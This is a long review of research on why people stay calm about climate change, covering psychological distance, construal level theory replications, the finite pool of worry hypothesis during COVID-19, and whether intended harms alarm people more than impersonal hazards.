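Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analysed interviews with 1,822 people across Great Britain in early 2010. On most questions, more people saw climate change as close than as distant:

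| Statement about climate change | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My local area is likely to be affected | 53% | 30% |
| It will mostly affect areas far away from here | 32% | 49% |
| It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 45% | 32% |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | 46% | 36% |

Forty-one percent of respondents said Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, and very few thought the effects would start more than 50 years in the future. Climate change seemed most distant in the hypothetical sense, since 70 percent were uncertain what its effects would be and 40 percent thought people exaggerated its seriousness. But uncertainty about the effects is weak evidence of distance, because climate scientists are uncertain about them too.

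In a later review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) also concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. The review covered 27 opinion polls from countries including China, Australia and the United States, according to the psychologist Ben Newell in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*. According to the environmental news site Grist, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1997 that global warming was already happening. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, 41 percent called climate change a very serious threat to their own country within 20 years. Grist also reports that other researchers often cite the British survey as if it had found that people see climate change as distant.

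*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people still tend to think climate change will harm others more than themselves. They can believe this and still expect serious harm at home. The belief is also probably correct for most people in rich countries, because poorer countries have fewer resources to cope with the damage. Being right about who will suffer most can make people less afraid for themselves, but it does not mean they fail to see the danger.

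### Distance, concern and action

In the British survey, people who saw climate change as closer were usually more concerned about it. Together, the measures of distance accounted for about 54 percent of the differences in concern. This figure overstates the importance of distance in the ordinary sense because Spence and colleagues measured hypothetical distance partly by asking whether climate change was really happening, whether humans were causing it and whether people exaggerated it. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will be less concerned whether or not it seems far away. Believing that climate change would mostly affect distant areas or developing countries was not significantly linked to concern after accounting for the other measures.

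The results for action were less consistent. People were more prepared to save energy if they expected climate change to affect their own area and people like them, but also if they thought it would mostly affect developing countries. Perhaps some were moved by the unfairness of harm to people who had done little to cause it. Brügger and colleagues summarise this too broadly, as a finding that people who saw climate change as distant were more motivated to act. When Spence and colleagues combined all the measures into one scale, greater distance went with less willingness to save energy. About three-quarters of that link disappeared when they took concern into account.

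This pattern would arise if distance lowered concern, and lower concern made people less willing to act. However, the survey questioned each person only once, so concern could instead be affecting how distant climate change seems. People who are already worried may pay more attention to local floods and heatwaves, and so come to see climate change as closer.

Later studies did not find a consistent link between psychological distance and action. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) surveyed two groups of just over 200 Australians. People in the first group who saw climate change as more distant were less willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment, but distance did not predict this willingness in the second group. In an experiment with 319 people, greater distance in time went with more environmental action. Van Valkengoed and colleagues likewise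 concluded that people who see climate change as more distant do not necessarily do less about it.

### Experiments that bring the danger closer

Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning people to see climate change described as near or distant. Brügger and colleagues call the use of near descriptions "proximising", and in 2015 they knew of three experiments that had tried it. One compared regional with national climate trends. Another used texts, maps and photographs to show flooding either in the British city where the study took place or in continental Europe. Neither of these two found that the closer version increased support for tackling climate change.

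In the remaining experiment, people who saw a poster about a local danger, such as forest fires, became more willing to act than people who saw no poster. People who saw a poster about global sea level rise did not. The study did not compare the two posters directly, so the result is weaker evidence for proximising than it appears. The difference between the posters could be small enough to be due to chance, even though only the local one differed significantly from no poster.

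By 2023, van Valkengoed and colleagues had examined 30 such studies. According to Grist, more than 80 percent found no evidence that emphasising near effects increased action or support for policies. This count could miss a small benefit if many of the studies were small, but it gives little reason to expect a large one. Emphasising near effects may also need to be combined with another message. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which neither making climate change feel imminent nor telling people about social norms increased environmental behaviour alone, but doing both did.

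A large field experiment later had a more positive result. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, worked with an Australian bank that emailed 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas before the 2023 fire season. Half received a general message about protecting their property, and the others received one that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48 percent (31 people) to 0.96 percent (62 people).

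Unlike most of this research, the experiment measured real behaviour, but more than 99 percent of both groups ignored the link. Both emails concerned the reader's own house, so the danger was equally near in each. Naming the suburb may have worked by making the email look less like junk mail. Clearing gutters also protects the person who does it, whereas cutting emissions mostly benefits others. Nobel and Hiscox defend reducing psychological distance in general by citing a test in 63 countries, where a message of this kind strengthened belief that climate change is a threat the most of the 11 tested.

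### What the theory predicts about bringing danger closer

The weak results for proximising may not count against construal level theory. Brügger and colleagues argue that the theory implies that distance changes which considerations people use, not that closeness makes them more willing to act. People judge a policy more by concrete matters, such as what others think of it, when it is due to start soon, and more by their values when it is years away.

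Bringing climate change closer could therefore backfire. Someone who cares about nature and other people has mostly abstract reasons to act, and a near focus may draw attention away from those reasons and toward the cost and inconvenience of acting, as with the carbon tax that seemed attractive until it was a month away. Brügger and colleagues add, from research on attachment to places, that people do not always care most about what is near. A person with strong feelings for the whole planet and few for their own town may find a local warning less moving than a global one.

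This objection reconciles the theory with the failed experiments but makes the theory less useful for explaining public calm. If distance can raise, lower or leave unchanged people's willingness to act, the distance of climate change does not explain why people do little about it. A theory compatible with all three results is also hard to test unless researchers say in advance how different people will respond.

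The two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* made a prediction of this more specific kind. Participants who focused on distant climate change relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk and decided what to support. Those who focused on near climate change relied more on fear. The prediction about fear can be written as:

support = *a* + *bF* + *cN* + *dFN*

Moving from a distant focus (*N* = 0) to a near one (*N* = 1) changes support by *c* + *dF*, where *F* is how afraid the person is. If *d* is positive, the change is more favorable among people who are more afraid. With illustrative values of −1 for *c* and 0.5 for *d*, support would rise by 1 for someone whose fear is 4, stay the same for someone whose fear is 2, and fall by 1 for someone who feels none. An experiment that reported only the average change could therefore find no effect even though many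 people had responded.

If this is right, describing a hazard as nearby gives more influence to the fear people already have, rather than making them afraid. That would fit with the idea that worry depends on emotional cues, because a local warning could be as dull as a global one. But closeness increased the influence of fear only when participants reported how afraid they were, and the predicted pattern did not appear when the experimenters tried to change people's fear. People who report more fear may differ in other ways, such as trusting scientists more, so the experiments do not establish that fear caused the difference.

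### Large replications

All of these arguments assume that distance makes people think more abstractly, but this effect has not held up well. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The study used the most common measure of abstraction, a questionnaire that offers a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Participants imagined the actions in a close or a distant setting.

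| Kind of distance | Close setting | Distant setting | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Spatial | New flat just outside the home city | New flat near a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar person does them | A dissimilar person does them | – | −0.27 |
| Hypothetical | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | – | 0.03 |

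A positive effect means people chose more abstract descriptions in the distant setting. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable earlier experiments to repeat for social and hypothetical distance, so they designed new ones on the same pattern. Only the effect of time was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, and it was less than a tenth as large as in the original experiment. People who imagined acting next year chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.1 among those who imagined acting tomorrow.

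Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this was a fault of the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and participants described people like themselves more favourably. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how positive each description was.

The original experiments on time and space had only 32 and 68 participants, which may explain why their results were so different. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* with two equal groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in total:

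participants needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 31 ÷ *d*²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 requires about 4,900 people. The typical earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 or more. Studies this small find a weak effect mainly when chance exaggerates it, so if journals publish mostly positive results, the effect will look strong in the literature. An earlier meta-analysis had found a medium-sized effect, but when Maier and colleagues reanalysed its data to correct for selective publication, their estimate was close to zero.

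The problem extends beyond this one questionnaire. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals.

Defenders of the theory responded to the multi-laboratory project in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or not reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the differences in distance were weak or confusing. They also report that a reanalysis and a new study both found an effect of distance in time.

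Inattention is unlikely to explain much of the failure. About 17 percent of participants could not correctly recall the setting they had imagined, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08, though no longer statistically significant. The settings do not seem to have been weak either. People rated next year as much further away than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98), and the gaps for the other kinds of distance were larger. However, each participant rated a setting from an experiment they had not taken part in, so the ratings do not measure how distant the actions felt to the people imagining them.

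The choice of questionnaire is a more serious limitation. The questionnaire can detect abstract thinking, because people's answers changed a great deal (*d* = 1.42) when experimenters told them to think more abstractly or concretely. But it measures only whether people think about why or how someone does something, not how vivid their mental picture is, which may matter more for fear.

### Beliefs about harm and vivid pictures

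A defender of construal level theory can make a similar point about the polls. People who say that climate change is already affecting their area are stating a belief about where harm falls, but they may still picture climate change vaguely, with none of the detail of the hot bus. Wang and colleagues note that Spence and colleagues discussed how abstractly people think about climate change but never measured it, and neither did the other surveys of how distant climate change seems.

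The reply is fair, and it fits the wider pattern of people rating climate change as dreadful without seeming very alarmed. But accepting it means giving up the claim that distance is the problem. If people who think climate change is here and now still picture it vaguely, something other than distance must be the cause. The explanation is then much the same as Weber's, that people hear about climate change in a form with few affective cues.

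Wang and colleagues measured distance and abstraction in three studies and found no relationship between them in any. One measure of abstraction was the questionnaire about everyday actions, but someone who thinks of locking a door as securing the house may still picture a flood in detail. They also asked people to estimate quantities, such as how much water a shower uses, on the theory that abstract thinkers give wider ranges. Neither task measures what people picture when they think about climate change, so these studies largely don't test the idea that a vague picture keeps them calm.

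Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24 to 42 percent. Newell attributes the rise largely to the bushfires of 2019–20, but doubts that describing the change as a fall in psychological distance adds to the explanation. The fires brought frightening images and first-hand losses, which could have made people more worried even if they already believed climate change had reached Australia.

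## Whether people have a limited supply of worry

Australians became more concerned about climate change between 2018 and 2022, even though the coronavirus arrived during that period. According to a well-known hypothesis called the finite pool of worry, its arrival should have reduced their concern, because people have a limited capacity for worry and more worry about one danger leaves less for others. If the hypothesis is right, a slow hazard could lose public concern whenever something more urgent came along, even if nobody had changed their mind about the hazard.

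The idea came from 1991 research by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer on whether people would rather have two events happen close together or at separate times. They proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping, and that these resources recover over time. This would explain why two pieces of bad news are harder to take on the same day than a week apart, but it would not obviously explain why worry about one danger should keep worry about another low for years.

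In 2006, Weber cited their work for the observation that as people worry more about one risk, they become less concerned about others. Weber warned that campaigners who frightened people about global warming might make them less worried about something else, so scientists and officials should decide which risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. For example, Weber suggested that Americans' greater concern about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to have reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. The experimental evidence came from a study of farmers.

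### The Argentine farmers

Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, asked 14 farmers from the Argentine Pampas to plan a season's crops on an imaginary farm. The farmers rated their worry about four things from 0 to 10. They then received a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that brings dry springs to the region, and planned the season again, with nothing else about the farm or the country changed.

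| Source of worry | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Significance of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 | *p* < 0.10 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | *p* < 0.05 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | *p* < 0.05 |
| Crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 | Not significant |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | – |

As the hypothesis predicts, worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell. But total worry also rose, by 2.4 points, whereas a fixed supply would have kept it the same. Worry about input prices rose more than three times as much as worry about politics fell. The fall in worry about politics was also not significant at the usual 5 percent level, which Weber's 2006 summary leaves out. Every farmer received the forecast, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice. The farmers may also have rated politics lower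 because taxes seemed less important next to a likely drought, not because they had run out of worry.

Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. With 14 farmers, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.81 to 0.04.

Even a precise figure would not show that each farmer had a fixed total of worry, because the correlation compares different people. Suppose a farmer on a flood plain rates climate at 9 and politics at 5, while a farmer on a hill with a large tax bill rates climate at 5 and politics at 9. Their ratings have a perfect negative correlation. Yet a bad forecast could raise both farmers' worry about climate by a point without lowering their worry about politics.

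A positive correlation would not rule out a fixed total for each person either. Suppose a calm person always has 6 points of worry to divide between two dangers and an anxious person always has 16. If both split their points evenly, the calm person rates each danger 3 and the anxious person rates each 8. The two sets of ratings are positively correlated because the anxious person worries more about both dangers, yet neither person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about the other.

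A proper test follows the same people over time:

change in worry about climate = *a* + *b* × (change in worry about the new danger)

The constant *a* covers everything else that affected people's worry about climate in the meantime. If the hypothesis is right, *b* should be negative. If total worry were fixed and divided only between these two concerns, *b* would be −1.

### Attention and rankings

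A person who stops talking about climate change during an epidemic may have become less worried about it, or may be just as worried whenever it comes up. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that more attention to one danger leaves less for others. It is easier to believe than a finite pool of worry, since people have only so many hours to read the news. However, people's ratings of their own attention do not always show this limit. The Argentine farmers also rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision. After the forecast, their rating for crop pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4, and none of the others fell.

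Surveys that ask people to rank issues create a trade-off even if neither worry nor attention is limited. In a hypothetical example, four people rate their worry about climate change and healthcare from 0 to 10. A pandemic then begins, but their worry about the two older problems stays the same.

| Person | Climate change | Healthcare | Pandemic | Top problem before | Top problem after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
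| Ann | 8 | 6 | 9 | Climate change | Pandemic |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 6 | Climate change | Climate change |
| Carla | 6 | 8 | 9 | Healthcare | Pandemic |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 4 | Healthcare | Healthcare |

The share who name climate change as the most important problem falls from 50 to 25 percent, although the average worry about it is still 6.5. The share would have fallen just as far if everyone had become half a point more worried about climate change. Gallup lets people name more than one problem, which reduces the trade-off but does not remove it, because few people will list everything that worries them. A fall in an issue's rank is therefore good evidence that something else has become more pressing, but not that anyone worries less about the issue.

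### Tests during the pandemic

Researchers could test the hypothesis when the coronavirus gave people almost everywhere a large new worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four ratings of how serious climate change is did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it is for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more likely to accept that climate change is real and that humans are causing it. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat than the virus to the future of the world, while 33 percent chose the virus.

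Protests and wildfires in 2019 could have raised concern just before the pandemic lowered it. But ratings changed no differently among people who had heard about these events than among people who had not. A bigger problem is that the survey asked how serious climate change is, which people can judge without feeling anything. If the pandemic had reduced worry without changing beliefs, the answers might not have shown it.

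Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, analysed answers from 7,998 people in Norway who said how worried they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus reached the country, and again a year later. Worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The average for all respondents in each year, including those who took part only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5.

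If the virus had used up people's worry, those most afraid of infection should have lost the most worry about climate change. Among the 2,065 people who answered both sets of questions, fear of infection was unrelated to the change in climate worry. The researchers measured this fear only in 2021, but hardly anyone in Norway can have felt much of it a year earlier, so the 2021 level is a fair measure of the increase. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry, although they were about as afraid of the virus as most older people. Still, Norwegians were not very worried about catching the virus themselves, and greater fear might have had a larger effect. The survey also did not ask about other worries that the pandemic brought, such as losing a job.

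The most extensive test is *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber. They tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited, but that there may be a finite pool of attention.

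The regression tables for an earlier version of the paper, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, show that some of these effects were small. They cover 15,271 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. For every unit increase in the logarithm of daily cases, worry about climate change rose by 0.01 points and how much people said they thought about it fell by 0.01 points. How much they talked about it did not change significantly.

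The same tables do not rule out the original hypothesis. Worry about climate change also fell by about 0.001 of a point a day, separately from any link with case numbers. Allowing for rounding, that is a total of between 0.1 and 0.4 of a point over the whole period. This decline may have had nothing to do with the virus, but if the pandemic wore people down gradually, instead of affecting them more on days with more cases, its effect would appear in the decline.

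### Worry that spreads

In several studies, people who were more worried about COVID-19 were also more worried about climate change. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) found this in two large European surveys and concluded that fear of the virus reinforced concern about the climate. Sisco's team found the same pattern in a survey of 5,059 American adults. After they controlled for party and ideology, each extra point of worry about the virus was associated with 0.49 of a point more worry about climate change.

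One possible reason is that fear of one danger makes other dangers seem worse. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a newspaper-style story about a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often people die from unrelated causes. Another possible reason is that some people worry more about everything. General anxiety cannot fully explain the American result, because anxious people should also worry more about illegal immigration, and worry about the virus was almost unrelated to worry about immigration (0.01). Trust in scientists could explain the result, since scientists were warning about both the virus and the climate.

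Most of this evidence compares different people, so it has the same weakness as the farmers' correlation. A 2020 poster by Sisco and colleagues comes closer to the right test. They reported that people whose worry about the virus had increased were more worried about climate change, but this does not quite show that their worry about climate change had increased too.

Ukrainians whose lives were most changed by the war were also more likely to be highly worried about climate-related weather. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of the 1,052 people who said the war had changed their life completely, 56 percent were highly worried about suffering from such weather in the next three years, compared with 44 percent of the 444 people whose lives it had affected least. There was no survey from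 before the war to compare with, and people who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of another. Losing heating and electricity would also make bad weather more dangerous. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a supply of worry so small that a war would exhaust it.

A study in Japan shows a pattern closer to what the hypothesis predicts. According to Gregersen and colleagues, it found that after the 2011 earthquake, greater anxiety about some hazards, such as a nuclear accident, went with less anxiety about global warming and even chemical food additives. People may have had less worry left for other hazards, or they may have rated each hazard against the worst one they could think of, which would make food additives seem trivial beside a reactor meltdown.

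### What happened to attention

The evidence that attention shifted is stronger, and most of it comes from social media. Evensen and colleagues counted how many of nearly 124 million British tweets contained the word "climate". The share fell from 0.145 percent in the year ending February 2020 to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Every month in the later period had a lower share than any month in the earlier one.

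Shares of tweets also force a trade-off, because they have to add up to 100 percent, but this explains little of the fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total, and adding that many new tweets would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143 percent. Even if a quarter of all tweets had been about the pandemic, the climate share would have been about 0.109 percent. Some of the remaining fall may have happened because lockdown ended the large climate protests of 2019.

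Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that the number of tweets about climate change also fell between 2019 and 2021, although more people were using Twitter. On days with more coronavirus cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for a finite pool of worry. The change in tone is more interesting than the number of tweets, which measures attention rather than worry. However, the people who kept tweeting about climate change during the pandemic may have differed from those who stopped, for example because they did it for a living.

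In the tweets and news articles that Sisco and colleagues collected, more attention to the virus went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, which had no obvious connection to it. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to the virus, which was plainly affecting both.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Studies of the recession after the 2008 financial crisis give more support to the original hypothesis. Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down when unemployment rises* (2010) describes research in which Californians became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue when unemployment rose in their county. The environment could fall in that ranking without anyone worrying less about it, and Google searches measure attention rather than worry. But studies by Lorraine Whitmarsh in Britain and by Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal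 in the United States reported that concern about climate change itself fell. American worry about climate change was also low in Gallup's 2011 poll, when unemployment was still high.

A recession could lower concern about climate change for three reasons, each of which should affect people's attitudes differently. If people have run out of worry, they should care less about climate change even when acting on it would cost them nothing. If they are short of money, they should stay worried but resist anything that raises their bills. If the cause is political, concern should fall mostly among supporters of parties that have turned against climate policy.

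Evensen and colleagues quote Whitmarsh's finding that the loss of concern was "expressed through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue". A shortage of worry does not easily explain doubt, because being too worried about a job to worry about the climate gives no one a reason to decide that climate scientists are wrong. People who can't afford a remedy may find it more comfortable to think they don't need one, and politicians who oppose a carbon price in a slump have a reason to encourage that belief. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes a study of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, which examined both economic conditions and the rise of right-wing populist parties sceptical about climate change. The two overlapped in time, so a simple comparison of concern before and after the crisis cannot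 separate their effects.

The pandemic is a partial test of these explanations because it was also an economic crisis. In the six cities that Sisco's team surveyed, people worried more about the economy and their jobs when case numbers were higher, but they did not worry less about climate change. Economic worry alone apparently does not drive out worry about the climate. However, governments replaced much of the lost income in 2020, so the pandemic is weaker evidence of what happens when households are short of money. Evensen and colleagues suggest another difference, that by 2020 climate change had become a lasting concern for many people in Britain and was harder to displace than a decade earlier.

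### The hypothesis that survives

Macchia and Oswald (2024) write that recent work found no finite pool of worry inside a typical person. That is close to right for worry measured over months, though small declines like the one in Norway remain possible. The studies provide little evidence about shorter periods. A parent waiting for a child's test results may be unable to worry about anything else that afternoon, and surveys a year apart would not detect this. Such a limit would be closer to what Linville and Fischer had in mind, since the emotional resources they described recover with time.

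The evidence supports a narrower claim than Weber's. When a new danger dominates the news and conversation, people pay less attention to dangers that seem unrelated to it but, when asked, say they are about as worried about them as before. Weber's advice about choosing which risks to publicise still applies because space in the news is limited, even if frightening people about one danger, whether from the climate or from AI, does not use up their capacity to fear another.

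Limited attention helps explain why almost no Americans name climate change as the country's most important problem, even though so many worry about it. It affects sudden hazards too, since terrorism also lost attention during the pandemic. But a terrorist attack puts terrorism back in the news at once, while another slightly warmer year doesn't do the same for climate change. Slow hazards probably lose attention as easily as other dangers and have fewer chances to regain it.

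It is less clear how much lost attention matters for policy. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Philipp Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after reading a message that mentioned the virus or Russian aggression than after reading one only about the climate. But in an experiment in Germany, Adrian Rinscheid and Sebastian Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action.

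## Deliberate threats compared with impersonal hazards

Some psychologists think climate change is easy to ignore partly because, unlike Russian aggression, it has no obvious culprit. The best-known version of this argument is a newspaper essay by the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert, *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006). Gilbert claimed that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, and that terrorism has all four while global warming has none.

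### Gilbert's four features

According to Gilbert, people react strongly to threats that someone intends. They worry more about anthrax than about influenza because an anthrax attack is deliberate, while influenza is a natural accident. Yet anthrax kills almost nobody in a typical year, and he said influenza killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. People also react to threats that offend them morally. Gilbert joked that if eating kittens caused climate change, millions would be protesting in the streets.

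The other two features are immediacy and suddenness. People duck a baseball within milliseconds but are much worse at responding to dangers that are years away. They also accept gradual changes that they would reject if the same changes happened overnight, as Los Angeles residents accepted decades of worsening traffic. Research on discounting and shifting baselines gives these two claims some support but does not test the claims about intention and moral offence.

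Gilbert's essay reports no experiments. In Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a blog post that reprints the essay, he recalls that a newspaper editor asked him why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming, and that the answers came to him quickly. His comparison of global warming with terrorism cannot show which of the four features matters, because he says the two dangers differ in all of them. Gilbert also doesn't say whether a threat needs all four features to cause alarm or whether one is enough.

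### The observation and the evolutionary explanation

According to Gilbert, threats with these features provoke stronger reactions than equally harmful threats without them. He argued that natural selection favoured brains that watch for enemies because our ancestors' "greatest threat was a man with a stick". He could be right about how people react even if this evolutionary explanation is false. Children spend years learning what other people want and which of them are dangerous, and that experience might be enough to make adults wary of enemies.

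To test the observation, researchers can change one feature of a danger while keeping its likelihood and harm the same, and measure how worried people are. The evolutionary explanation needs evidence that the reaction develops without much teaching, for example in infants, in very different societies or in related species. O'Neill and colleagues describe experiments in which infants reacted more strongly to a toy thrown from the direction of a toy train than from the direction of a person's hand. The infants seemed to expect people, not trains, to throw things. Other researchers have studied how fish, dogs and infant monkeys perceive signs that something is alive or is an agent, meaning that it acts by itself. Such research can show that the ability to recognise agents appears early or in other species, but it does not show that harm from agents is more frightening than other harm.

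The example of a man with a stick is also a doubtful starting point, because disease and hunger were serious threats to early humans too, and many psychologists think disgust evolved partly to protect people from infection. Evolution may have given people the capacity for moral outrage, but what outrages them seems especially changeable. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage when Gilbert wrote his essay, and most supported it within a decade.

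### Human-caused, negligent and intended harm

A harm can be human-caused without being anybody's aim or even anybody's fault. Climate change is human-caused, so it matters which of these distinctions people respond to. A river that dries up and ruins the crops downstream could have any of these causes:

| Kind of cause | Why the river dried up | Rough equivalent in the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Too little rain fell | An ordinary hot summer |
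| Human but blameless | A well drained it in a way nobody could have predicted | Burning coal in 1800 |
| Negligent | A landowner dug a well without checking what it would do | Approving a power station without considering its emissions |
| Foreseen side effect | A landowner wanted the water and knew the farmers would lose theirs | Burning coal today |
| Intended | A landowner wanted to ruin the farmers | None |

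People do not always separate deliberate threats from impersonal hazards. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a programme to make money, knowing but not caring that it will also affect the environment. According to *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, most people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was bad, but most said he did not help it intentionally when the side effect was good. Many people might therefore describe an oil company's contribution to warming as intentional, even though the company wants only to sell oil.

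### Experiments on intended harm

People judge intentional harm to be worse than accidental harm, which Cushman (2015) calls one of the most reliable findings in moral psychology. This could be a judgement about the person who caused the harm. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) tested whether people also think the harm itself is larger.

In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made an honest mistake, and others that he had lost the money on purpose to make the staff work harder. In both versions, the employees suffered the same loss and did not know the motive. People who thought the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

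In another experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*, participants read about farmers whose river had dried up, then saw seven costs in quick succession and estimated the total. The correct answer was $2,862. Participants told that the cause was a lack of rain gave an average of $2,753, while those told that a landowner had diverted the water to damage the crops gave about $5,100. The difference persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate. According to the association's *Intent to Harm*, it also persisted when the researchers provided a separate space for punitive damages, so that participants did not need to inflate the total to punish the landowner.

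The river experiment compares a natural cause with a malicious one, so by itself it cannot separate the effect of intention from the effect of human involvement. The experiment with the executive can, because a person caused the loss in both versions. But participants may have used its harm ratings to express disapproval, which is harder to do when the task is a sum with a correct answer.

Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) points out that people exaggerated the deliberate damage but were nearly right about the natural damage. The experiment is therefore evidence that people overreact to enemies, not that they overlook harm from nature. The overreaction could still hurt the response to climate change if money for both dangers comes from the same budget. Ames and Fiske were concerned that governments may spend too much on preventing terrorist attacks and too little on problems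 such as global warming and malnutrition.

Ames and Fiske attributed the exaggeration to a desire to blame. Once they accounted for how much people wanted to blame and punish the person responsible, intention had no further effect on how large the harm seemed. But they only measured the desire to blame, so people may have wanted to blame someone more because they thought the damage was worse. They could not run the same analysis on the drought, because nobody had caused the lack of rain.

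Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated accidental and intentional harms that covered an equivalent range. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harm lower than people without legal training did but rated intentional harm about the same.

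All of these studies concern harm that has already happened. Anger at a culprit can lead people to exaggerate past damage without making them more afraid of future harm. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, people supported harsher punishment for deliberately damaging an object (an average rating of 37) than for accidentally hurting a person (21), which is hard to explain by fear. People also aren't necessarily more willing to help when there is a culprit. *Belief in a Just What?* cites research in which disasters that people attributed to nature led to more altruism and community support than disasters they attributed to other people.

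### Experiments on human-caused harm

Harm can seem worse when people cause it, even unintentionally. *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments. Participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after receiving identical information about the risks. Human involvement cannot explain this second result, since people build both. Siegrist and Sütterlin attributed it to the feelings people already had about each technology, which fits the affect heuristic.

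The result for human-caused harm makes public calm about climate change more puzzling, because people who accept that humans are warming the planet should find the damage worse than the same damage from a natural change. They may not if they already think of floods and heatwaves as natural. People may also be responding to interference with nature rather than to blame. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* describes man-made hazards as the result of such interference, with genetically modified food as an example. A warmer summer looks like any other summer, so people may not see it as artificial in the way they see a new food additive.

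### Why climate change may not seem like a moral wrong

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff expanded on Gilbert's second feature in *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012). They argued that climate change is too complex and abstract to provoke a quick moral intuition, and that people blame one another less for unintended harm. People who drive and fly also have a reason to deny that they are doing wrong, because admitting it would make them feel guilty. Uncertainty about the effects leaves room for wishful thinking, and many of the victims live far away or in the future. Markowitz and Shariff added that campaigners often appeal to moral values that matter more to liberals than to conservatives, which could contribute to the large gap in concern between American political parties.

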